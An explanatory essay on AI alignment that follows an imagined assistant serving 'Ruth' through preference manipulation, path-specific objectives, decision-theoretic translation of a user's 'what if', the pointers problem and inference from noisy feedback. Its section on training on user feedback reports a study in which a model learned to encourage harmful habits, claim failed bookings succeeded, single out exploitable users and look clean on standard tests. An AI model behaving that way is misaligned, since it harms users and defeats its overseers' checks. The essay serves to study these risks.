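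Every objective that rules out the casino also rules out the opera. Judging by old tastes penalizes any education that teaches people to enjoy or value something new, because the benefits appear only when judged by the new tastes. Kosoy's distinction between discovering a taste and acquiring one may not separate the two cases either, since Ruth could be acquiring a new taste in both.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes this point with two examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if an AI turned him into a believer. Diana is tired and wants her AI personal trainer to leave her alone, but once it has got her exercising, she is glad it nudged her. Most people would object to the change in Bob, and many would approve of the change in Diana. Both examples have the same states, actions, probabilities and scores, so an objective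 that depends only on these can't allow one change and forbid the other.

The model may leave out the facts that distinguish the two cases, such as how addictive gambling is. The paper acknowledges this but says designers probably couldn't include every relevant fact, or get people to express all of them as scores.

### Would a well-meaning assistant do it?

On the first morning, the assistant could simply ask Ruth whether she would like it to get her interested in slot machines, and then ask the same about opera. She would probably refuse slot machines and might accept opera. The DR-MDP has no direct way to express these answers, because it scores what happens to her, not the change in her tastes. The paper lists this among its limitations.

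This supports the view that intent alignment is enough. People don't want to be manipulated. An assistant that carries out the casino plan knowing that Ruth would object is acting in bad faith, like the AI in Christiano's example that hides its plot. An intent-aligned assistant only needs a good idea of what Ruth would say if she heard the plan, not a theory of which influences are legitimate.

But the argument holds only if the assistant aims at what Ruth wants when it acts, including how she wants her tastes to develop. If it aimed at "whatever Ruth wants" without specifying when, it could succeed by changing her, since by the fifth day she does want to go to the casino. Christiano's act-based agents come close to having the right aim because they follow their user's present preferences.

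Most of an AI's influence on what a user wants is too small or too gradual for anyone to ask about. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research suggesting that people partly form their preferences while expressing them. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their preference was weak beforehand. Their stated preferences also vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or name a price. If Ruth's assistant shows her three boats and asks which she likes best, the question may strengthen whatever preference she had. Trying to be neutral wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant still has to present the boats in some way.

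Users also want some of this influence. A language tutor or therapist that didn't change people would be useless, and schools deliberately try to teach fairness and self-control. So a rule against changing the user at all would be wrong, and developers who write rules against manipulation have to decide which kinds of influence to prohibit.

The most serious difficulty is that a changed user may approve of the change. If developers learn what users want from ratings at the end of the holiday, the casino gets excellent ratings. A model trained on those ratings could falsely conclude that people like Ruth enjoy being introduced to gambling. It would still be trying to do what she wants, and her later approval would reinforce its mistake. An assistant with this motive won't influence Ruth in ways it knows she would reject, but the motive doesn't protect her if training has already rewarded influencing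 her this way.

### Removing the reason to change her

One remedy is to calculate the assistant's score so that changing Ruth can't raise it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what the AI's action affects and what affects its score. In the casino plan, one chain of arrows runs from the assistant's action to Ruth's tastes and on to the score. Farquhar and colleagues use the rule that an AI can have an incentive to control something only if such a path runs through it. They remove the path from the calculation as follows:

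1. Mark some part of the situation, here Ruth's tastes, as "delicate". A delicate thing is one for which it is hard to specify a good outcome, and which deliberate action can easily damage.
2. Choose a default action, such as planning nothing, and estimate how her tastes would develop under it.
3. Predict what each possible action would lead to, but score the result as if her tastes had developed as they would under the default.
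4. Take the action with the best score.

An ordinary agent judges action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*a*</sub>), where *Z*<sub>*a*</sub> is what the delicate part becomes if the agent does *a*. A path-specific objective replaces this with *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*d*</sub>), where *d* is the default action. The casino plan then scores 9 instead of 81, so the assistant takes her sailing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and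 then took the short path, which was now clear.

They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, and it would let an assistant adapt when Ruth's tastes change on their own. The assistant has no reason to change her tastes, but if it got her hooked on slot machines by accident, it would also have no reason to undo the change and would go on to plan casino days for her.

In a second experiment, a simulated system recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. They didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An AI can change people without having any incentive to, so the method keeps users safe only if the AI's unintended effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call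 this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. It could fail if, for example, the articles that most interest a user also radicalize her.

The method also requires designers to know what affects what, to measure tastes at least partly, and to estimate how those tastes would have developed without the AI. Beyond a single step, they can't learn the effects they need from experiments alone, though they can calculate them in a simulation. A guess might be good enough for a ten-day holiday, but nobody knows what Ruth would have liked at seventy-five if she had never had an assistant.

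Designers must also decide what to treat as delicate, which is an ethical choice. If they included Ruth's beliefs, the calculation would remove the assistant's incentive to manipulate her, but also its incentive to teach her about fund fees when the benefit comes from changing what she believes.

### Training a model on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit users who give them a thumbs-up. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers repeatedly trained it towards the replies that got the best feedback and away from those that got the worst.

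The conversations covered four kinds of situation. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling, and approved when they got it. Others asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. A third group was undecided about doing something risky. The last group asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged the habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the downsides of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Agreeing with such views is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Earlier studies had found that language models are sycophantic, but Williams and colleagues say it was unclear how much of this came from training on feedback and how much from the text models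 first learn from. In their experiment, political sycophancy was already high at the start and rose with training.

They then made the test more realistic by letting only some of the users with harmful habits reward bad advice. When just 2% did, the model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. Such a model is hard to catch because a tester who resembles the other 98% will see nothing wrong. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were also no worse than before training.

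The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training material. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

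The experiment shows that an incentive can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it, but it doesn't establish what the model was trying to do. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often seemed willing to deceive users for their own good. This isn't enough to conclude that the model meant well, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues think training had distorted this model's reasoning to justify whatever earned rewards.

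The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some behaved unrealistically. The model could also win approval without changing what users wanted. The researchers call its behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. Users with harmful habits were ready to approve of bad advice from the start, so a path-specific objective that protected their preferences wouldn't have removed the model's incentive to give it.

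### How well current models persuade

An AI's motive to change people matters more if the AI is good at changing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further people moved than a control group that chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and they moved people by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders whom the researchers assessed individually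 did better than the AI average.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can provide. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were false.

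In another experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results measure how well models persuade when researchers instruct them to, so they don't show that a model would try to change Ruth's mind unasked. They also don't show that a model could give her a new preference, since agreement with a policy depends on beliefs as well as preferences.

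The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation seems unlikely to change someone for long, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Their participants had one short conversation about each proposal, whereas Ruth's assistant could return to a subject every week for years.

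## Translating the user's "what if" into the AI's terms

An assistant that understands Ruth's tastes and doesn't change them can still choose plans she would reject. She judges a plan by what she thinks would happen if the assistant carried it out, but the assistant may use a different meaning of "if" when it plans. Shah thought intent alignment might not cover this case.

### Two ways to think about one flat

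Suppose Ruth wants to buy a flat that is worth $100,000 to her. The seller will name a single price, and her AI assistant will accept or refuse it for her. The seller has watched the same assistant buy flats for other people, so he can predict what it will do. If he predicts that it would refuse $90,000, he asks $60,000. Otherwise, he asks $90,000. The assistant would accept $60,000 in either case.

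Ruth sees herself as choosing which kind of assistant to send. One that refuses to pay 90 gets the flat for 60, which leaves her 40 better off. One that agrees to pay 90 leaves her only 10 better off, so she would rather send the one that refuses.

The assistant chooses after it hears the price. If the price is 90, accepting gains 10 and refusing gains nothing. The assistant can no longer influence the price, so it accepts. The seller asked 90 because he expected the assistant to reason this way.

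Ruth and the assistant disagree because she lets the price vary with the assistant's policy, while the assistant treats the price as fixed. They agree about what the flat is worth and how the seller behaves, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so learning more about her preferences or about sellers wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Refusing 90 can be the better policy even if the seller sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose he is wrong with probability *q*, whichever policy the assistant has. An assistant that refuses 90 then gains 40(1 − *q*) on average, because a wrong prediction leads to a price of 90 and no sale. An assistant that accepts 90 gains 10(1 − *q*) + 40*q* on average. Refusing is better as long as *q* is below 3/7, which means the seller has to be right more than about 57% of the time.

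Philosophers call a purer version Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory considers only what your act causes, so it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats your act as evidence about what is in the closed box, so it recommends taking only that one. In a less tidy, everyday version, drivers who know that a driverless car always gives way can cut in front of it, so the car's general caution affects the situations it meets.

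### Kosoy's translation

Kosoy needed an answer because the AI in her dialogic scheme asks its user what she expects to happen. She assumes that there is some sense, meaningful to the user, in which the user selects the AI's policy. From the user's point of view the policy is then her own act, and everything the AI goes on to do or observe is part of the outcome. Her beliefs take the form

σ : Π → Δ((*A* × *O*)<sup>ω</sup>)

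Here Π is the set of policies, and (*A* × *O*)<sup>ω</sup> is the set of endless histories in which the AI's actions, from *A*, alternate with its observations, from *O*. Δ stands for probability distributions over those histories. So σ takes a policy and returns the probability of each history that might follow. The actions in those histories must be ones the policy would take. In the flat example, σ(refuse 90) gives probability 1 to "the seller asks 60 and the assistant buys", and σ(accept 90) gives probability 1 to "the seller asks 90 and the assistant buys".

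An AI that plans one action at a time can't use σ as it stands. An ordinary model of the world gives the likely results of each action after each history, and has no place for a price that depends on the whole policy. Kosoy converts σ into a model the AI can use:

1. An imagined adversary, whom she calls Murphy, guesses the AI's policy.
2. The world then behaves as the user expects it to behave under the guessed policy.
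3. If the AI ever acts against the guess, it immediately enters a state that Kosoy calls Nirvana, where it receives the maximal reward for ever.
4. The AI values each policy by the worst result that Murphy can bring about, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

For the flat, this gives:

| The assistant's policy | Murphy guesses "refuse 90" | Murphy guesses "accept 90" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
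| Refuse 90 | Price 60, buys, gains 40 | Price 90, refuses, enters Nirvana | 40 |
| Accept 90 | Price 60, buys, gains 40 | Price 90, buys, gains 10 | 10 |

Murphy wants the assistant to do badly. If the assistant's policy is to refuse 90, a wrong guess would send it to Nirvana, so Murphy guesses correctly. If its policy is to accept 90, a wrong guess would go undetected, because both policies accept 60, but the assistant would get 40 instead of 10, so Murphy again guesses correctly. Refusing 90 is therefore worth 40 and accepting it is worth 10, the same values Ruth gave them, and the assistant refuses.

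Without Nirvana, planning for the worst case wouldn't be enough. Refusing a price of 90 would earn nothing, so the policy of refusing would have a worst case of 0, and the assistant would accept.

The reward also has to be big enough. If Nirvana were worth only 5, Murphy would choose to guess wrong, and the policy of refusing would be worth 5. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a technical account of the theory behind the device, makes the reward infinite so that it always outweighs what the AI loses when the environment mispredicts it. With a finite reward, the device can fail if the predictor bases its behaviour on what the AI would do in very unlikely situations or in the distant future.

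Kosoy extends the method to users who can't give exact probabilities. If Ruth thinks the seller would ask either 60 or 70 from someone who refuses, but doesn't know which is more likely, Murphy chooses between those possibilities too, so refusing is worth 30. If the AI acts partly at random, a single action can't show that Murphy guessed the wrong odds, so Kosoy uses statistical tests on a longer record.

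### When does Ruth make her choice?

An agent is *updateless* to the extent that it sticks to the policy that looked best before it made its observations, instead of choosing again based on them. An assistant that refuses 90 after hearing the price is updateless about the price. Updatelessness comes in degrees because the agent can compare policies using what it knew at an earlier or later time.

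Kosoy's translation gives the AI the same degree of updatelessness as its user. If the user's "what if" starts from a particular moment, as though she had committed to a policy then, the AI's starts from that moment too.

Suppose Ruth set up the assistant in January. The seller studied it in March and settled on a price, which he will announce in June. In May, Ruth thinks about what she wants the assistant to do. If her "what if" starts in May, the seller has already chosen the price, though she doesn't know it. Whatever he chose, accepting 90 is at least as good as refusing 90, so she wants the assistant to accept. If her "what if" starts in January, the seller's price depends on the policy she chose, and she wants the assistant to refuse.

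Someone who cares only about money could argue that January is the right answer, because people who think that way pay less for flats. A competent assistant could explain this to Ruth. But adopting the January view against her wishes would override her, and a translation that uses her own starting point avoids that.

Ruth may not have a settled starting point, though. She might favour a firm limit in the abstract, then be furious when the seller asks 90 and the assistant turns down a flat worth 100. If the seller had predicted badly, her anger would be easy to understand, because she would have lost the flat to a policy that did her no good on this occasion.

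To put the translation into practice, Kosoy suggests that the AI's designers could either explain to the user what the AI's "if" means or have the AI phrase its questions using the user's "if". The second is easier for Ruth, because the assistant only needs to ask, before anyone names a price, whether she wants it to have a firm limit. Property buyers often tell their agents this. A well-meaning assistant that knows how bargaining works would probably ask without Kosoy's mathematics, which matters more in situations where nobody thinks to ask.

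### Objections to the device

One reader found Nirvana distasteful because it felt like a proof by contradiction, and expected that people could do most worthwhile things without it. Kosoy wasn't sure she liked it either, but she didn't think it was that bad.

A critic of the device's use in Newcomb's problem went further, complaining that it adds situations with infinite value just so that the worst-case rule will ignore them, when the theorist could have deleted them by hand. In the flat example, that would mean deleting the table cell where the seller expects the assistant to accept 90 but the assistant refuses. He concluded that the theory returns only what the theorist put into it.

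Kosoy replied that she could do without Nirvana. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a version in which the probabilities of what happens next can add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. When the AI acts against the guessed policy, all the probability disappears and the history stops. But the AI tries to minimize its expected loss, and a stopped history adds no loss, so a contradiction still counts as the best possible outcome, which probably wouldn't satisfy the critic.

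Kosoy also had a better answer, about learning. Anyone looking at the table can cross out a box, but an AI that learns from experience doesn't start with the table. According to Kosoy, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an agent that uses her incomplete models provably reaches it if the game meets a condition called pseudocausality.

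The critic's complaint also matters less for a translation than for a theory of rational choice, because a translation should preserve the values it starts with. Ruth values the policies at 40 and 10, so the assistant's model should assign them the same values. The more serious problem is that the device sometimes produces different ones.

Suppose a different seller asks 60 only if he predicts that the assistant, on hearing that price, would also pay 10 for his worthless furniture. Otherwise he asks 90, which the assistant accepts. By Ruth's beliefs, an assistant that would buy the furniture gains 100 − 60 − 10 = 30, and one that would refuse it gains 100 − 90 = 10. But if Murphy guesses that the assistant would refuse, the seller asks 90, the assistant pays, and it never gets to disprove the guess. Both policies therefore have a worst case of 10, so the assistant has no reason to prefer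 the one that Ruth thinks is three times as good.

Pseudocausality fails, roughly, when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. It fails here because an assistant that wouldn't buy the furniture never hears a price of 60, the only price at which the two policies differ. It holds for the first seller because the two policies there differ at a price of 90, and an assistant that would accept 90 does hear that price. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies its method to several famous puzzles, and the method fails only on a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which has the same structure as the furniture example.

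It helps if the second seller makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of the time he asks 60 even though he expects the assistant not to buy the furniture. A wrong guess then has a 5% chance of being revealed, which is enough if Nirvana is infinitely good. If Nirvana is worth a finite amount *R*, Murphy's wrong guess gives the assistant 0.95 × 10 + 0.05*R*. This has to be more than 30, so *R* has to be more than 410.

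In the version without Nirvana, the assistant has to rely on repetition. The chance that a wrong guess survives *n* purchases is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at the fifty-ninth purchase. Repetition might be good enough for a program that trades all day, but not for Ruth, who is buying one flat.

Kosoy leaned towards thinking that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed when the predictor is perfect. To succeed, the AI would have to follow its plan even after seeing something its hypothesis had ruled out, but an agent that learns should drop the hypothesis at that point. She called this debatable, and later said that her newer, physicalist framework handles the simplest repeated version correctly. Her argument is reasonable as a claim about what a rational agent can learn, but it is less helpful to Ruth. Ruth can easily believe that the second seller behaves this way, and her assistant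 would then be planning with something other than her belief.

### When the AI's world lacks what the user values

So far, Ruth and her assistant have at least agreed on what flats and prices are. But she may also care about something that the assistant's model of the world doesn't include.

John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines a person as an ideal reasoner with her own model of the world. Most of what the model contains is latent, meaning that she infers it rather than observing it directly. She receives light and sound, and from these infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Her values depend on how these latent things really are. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she may want him to be living happily somewhere, and not just to believe that he is, even though she may never find out.

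Someone might also want ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. An AI that plans with her model of the world will repeat her mistakes, but a better model may not include the things she values. Wentworth asks what, if anything, the latent variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means.

A similar problem arises with the shares that Ruth's father left her, which she wants to keep. If the assistant sold all 400 on Monday and bought 400 on Tuesday, she might feel that it had sold her inheritance. But her broker pools its clients' shares and records only how many each client owns, so nothing in its records would make her right or wrong.

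The obvious ways of asking Ruth have weaknesses. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. She doesn't notice it, because she marks a world down only when its pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported. Ruth's monthly letter will list 400 shares whether or not the assistant sold any in between, so the assistant learns nothing from her approval of the letter.

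The AI could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she would have to predict their effects using a model that may be wrong, and some actions might not fit into her model at all. Wentworth's example is asking premodern people about genetic engineering. Watching what she does wouldn't help much either. Her choices can reflect false beliefs, as they did with the fund fees, and they reveal little about how much she cares about people her choices can't affect.

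### Trusting a model that isn't yours

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski uses depression as the example instead of ghosts. People talk about depression as a single underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of it as one thing, and an AI's model contained the symptoms but no single condition called depression. If the AI adopted people's cruder model, it would treat them less effectively than it could. If it aimed to make them believe it had cured their depression, it would have an incentive to fool them.

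Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks there may not be a good one, and would like the AI to fail gracefully in that case instead of using the least bad translation. He recommends starting from the user's point of view. She might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is better than she could herself, even without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. An AI should therefore use models that, by the user's own beliefs, accurately track the things she cares about.

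This would let Ruth's assistant use a far better model of the economy than hers, provided she has reason to trust it. The assistant would also have to learn her beliefs. An AI that knew her values perfectly but relied on a theory she had good reason to distrust could still make plans she would be right to reject.

Demski's standard doesn't help when the user doesn't know what would count as getting it right. He imagines a society whose members explain nearly all their morals, including honesty and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they already have some idea of how they would live without that belief, an AI can learn it from them. But they might be completely lost, and might not trust their first reactions to learning that ghosts don't exist. They could keep their morals and drop the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or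 go through their values one at a time and ask which they would have held anyway. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to decide.

Ruth's case is less dramatic. When she learns about the pool, she may laugh and say that any 400 shares will do. She may ask for a paper certificate with her name on it. Or she may decide that she just never wanted to sell what her father had bought. The assistant couldn't learn which of these she "really" meant from a better model of the stock market.

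### The case for leaving translation to the AI

The best reply to Wentworth, from a commenter on his post, is that a very capable AI will probably understand both what people mean by their words and what a more intelligent speaker with more coherent concepts would want those words to refer to. We could then tell it in English what we care about and let it find the matching parts of its own model. An assistant that has learned from a lot of human writing will know that people are sentimental about inheritances, and that when Ruth asks what would have happened in the crash "if you had acted differently", she may be asking about her choice of a cautious manager.

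Wentworth answered that the AI also has to do what he means. Suppose that training has made an AI want him to press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may know exactly what he intends and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button. The commenter considered this a separate problem of motivation. That seems right, and it favours intent alignment, since an intent-aligned AI, unlike this one, is motivated to do what he means.

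The reply still assumes that the AI understands her words as she does. Another commenter doubted this, using the same generator example. The AI's concept of the generator might include only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while the person's includes safety precautions, so they would use the same words for different things. Even a well-motivated AI wouldn't ask about the difference unless it suspected one, and it has less reason to suspect one when the conversation seems to be going well.

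It also assumes that the user means something definite. Jo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that developers train assistants as if people could clearly state their goals, although decades of behavioural research show that people often turn to an AI before their goals are fully formed. An assistant that treats such a request as complete can seem useful without serving the person's underlying needs. Jo and colleagues want assistants to help people form and refine their intent over time.

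That is good advice for the shares. Until the assistant told Ruth about the pool, she had no view on what would count as keeping them. The assistant's question may lead her to form one, and it shouldn't sell any shares while she thinks.

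## When the user's feedback is incomplete or contradictory

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth what would count as keeping her father's shares. If she never replies, it gets no information. If it asks three times in a year, and she says twice that any 400 shares will do and once that only the originals will, it gets information of doubtful quality. If she tells it never to touch the shares and also to move them to a cheaper broker, it can't obey both instructions, however carefully she worded them.

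### When she doesn't answer

Kosoy suggests two ways for her dialogic scheme to handle questions the user can't answer. Designers can assume that the questions the user can answer are enough, or they can weaken the regret bound so that it compares the AI with the best policy given every answer the AI could have obtained, rather than the best policy given everything the user knows.

Suppose Ruth has strong feelings about nursing homes that she can't put into words. The best plan someone could make knowing those feelings would be worth 10 to her. The best plan based on what she can say is worth 7, and the assistant's plan is worth 6. The assistant's regret is 4 by the original measure but only 1 by the weaker one.

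The weaker measure is fairer to the assistant, though Ruth still loses the other 3 points. The measure also depends on which questions the assistant thinks to ask. Ruth may have no idea how much she would pay to stay in her own home, yet find it easy to choose between two brochures. Kosoy also lets the user ask the AI questions, which should help, since people often can't answer until they know what would follow from each answer.

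In the meantime, the assistant has to choose what to do. Kosoy's AI begins with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it as it learns what is safe. But if a company offers Ruth cheap new shares until Friday, doing nothing means refusing them. Her silence might mean that she agrees, that she hasn't opened the message, or that she is sick of messages. An assistant that has worked for her for ten years can probably tell which. If it is trying to do what she wants, it has good reason to use that knowledge, and it doesn't need a theorem to do so.

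### When her answers vary

The standard way to model unreliable answers treats a person as a noisy judge of her own interests. If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the values she places on two options, the chance that she chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)))

The number *b* measures how reliable her choices are. When *b* is 0, she chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always picks the option she values more. She makes mistakes most often when she values the options nearly equally, which is realistic.

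Over the years the assistant asks Ruth a hundred times whether a spare $1,000 should go into savings (A) or towards a new kitchen (B). She picks savings 73 times. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Reliability, *b* | Gap, *u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub> | Chance of choosing savings | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She prefers saving and is fairly reliable |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | She prefers saving twice as strongly but is less reliable |
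| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers the kitchen and usually picks what she likes less |

The prediction depends only on the product of *b* and the gap, and that product is 1 in every row. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of 73% more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

Whether the gap is 1 or 2 doesn't matter if Ruth is equally reliable about everything, because doubling all her values leaves her ranking unchanged. But it does matter if her reliability varies by subject. Suppose she also picks better health insurance over cheaper insurance 73% of the time, but answers questions about health carelessly, with a *b* of 0.5. The insurance then matters twice as much to her as the savings do. An assistant that assumes a *b* of 1 for every subject will treat them as equally important when she can afford only one.

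A negative *b* can reasonably describe how someone makes one kind of decision, though it would be absurd as a description of the whole person. Someone who sells in every crash and buys back after every recovery usually picks the option that is worse by her own standards, and an AI that assumes a positive *b* will infer that she prefers to sell at low prices.

### Why watching her is not enough

This ambiguity is a specific case of a more general one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. An AI sees only the actions. The paper makes the AI's task as easy as possible by assuming it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

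Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner, because we can always choose a planner that produces her actual behaviour no matter what she wants. Whatever the AI does, some reward function it can't rule out gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

Scientists face something similar all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they get by with Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the razor fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Say that Ruth tends to hold on to shares that have lost money. Some very short explanations are:

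- She wants nothing at all, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation, such as that she wants to be secure but hates to admit a loss, also has to specify how strong the bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to get such details right.

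A worse problem arises if we take any sensible explanation of Ruth, reverse all her wants, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what she wants. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long. The table's last row shows the same problem for one question about a kitchen, but here it applies to her whole life.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They rule out such contrived languages. They also only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than silly ones, and support this with qualitative arguments.

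Ruth can tell the AI what she wants, but the theorem still applies because speech is also behaviour. An AI could consistently believe that she always means the opposite of what she says. Speech may still matter for another reason. Kosoy finds it plausible that only agents who use language have values definite enough to extend beyond what the agents would do on their own.

A better reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann raise themselves, is that people work out what others want every day and often agree about it. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. The human writing used to train a language model contains many examples of people applying these assumptions, in novels, court judgments and advice columns.

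This helps the case for intent alignment. If an AI aims at what Ruth *wants*, in the ordinary sense of the word, that sense already includes the normative assumptions, so the AI has no reason to take seriously the idea that she longs to be poor. But a model can learn how people interpret one another and use that only to predict what they will say next. Whether the assumptions also shape what it aims at depends on how its developers trained it, and the AI can't discover the right assumptions by watching Ruth more closely.

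Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because there is a lot of room between assuming that people are nearly rational and assuming only that explanations should be simple. Some researchers have tried to find assumptions in between by modelling particular errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour, since those beliefs may be wrong in complex tasks, and interpreting their feedback accordingly. If Ruth gives her assistant a terrible rating because she thinks it sold her father's shares, when it only moved them to another broker, the rating shows that she wants to keep the shares, not that she dislikes the new broker. To interpret the rating correctly, the assistant needs to be right about what she believes happened.

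### When her answers can't all hold

Ruth may prefer fund A to fund B because of the fees, fund B to fund C because of the returns, and fund C to fund A because it feels safer. No ranking of the three funds fits all three preferences. If the assistant acts on each in turn, it will move her money from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and she will pay three sets of charges for nothing.

A single circle of this kind proves little. Suppose she really ranks A above B and B above C, with gaps of 1 and a reliability of 1. If the assistant asks about each pair once, her answers will still form a circle, in one direction or the other, about 13% of the time.

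The noise model can't produce a persistent circle of preferences. If Ruth chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 73% of the time each, and her reliability is always 1, each choice requires a gap of 1 in value between the two funds. But the three gaps have to add up to zero, since they start and finish at the same fund. The model's best fit gives all three funds the same value, so an assistant that relies on it will infer that she doesn't care which fund she has, although she has a firm preference within every pair.

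Kosoy's remedy is for the AI to explain the contradiction to the user and ask her to resolve it. Ruth might say that she used different criteria each time she compared the funds, and that safety matters most to her.

The same remedy works for her two money rules, which are to keep a year's expenses in cash and never to sell at a loss. She spends $40,000 a year and has $28,000 in cash. The assistant can raise the missing $12,000 only by selling shares that she bought for $15,000, so it can't follow both rules. It tells her this, and she decides which rule to set aside, or perhaps that eight months of expenses is enough for now.

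An intent-aligned assistant would surely do this without a special requirement, because silently breaking either rule would ignore something Ruth explicitly asked for. There is less reason to think her decision reveals what she wanted all along. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Ruth may protect her shares if the assistant mentions the loss first, or her cash if it starts with the $12,000 gap in her reserve.

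The user may also reply that both rules matter and that the assistant should sort it out. That is a legitimate answer, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Learning from someone who makes mistakes

Abram Demski, who wrote about the ghosts, has the more ambitious aim of an AI that can learn what people mean by "should" when no single piece of their feedback is certain to be right. He bases this on how children learn a language. The adults around them make mistakes and can't state most of the rules of grammar, yet nearly every child learns to speak correctly.

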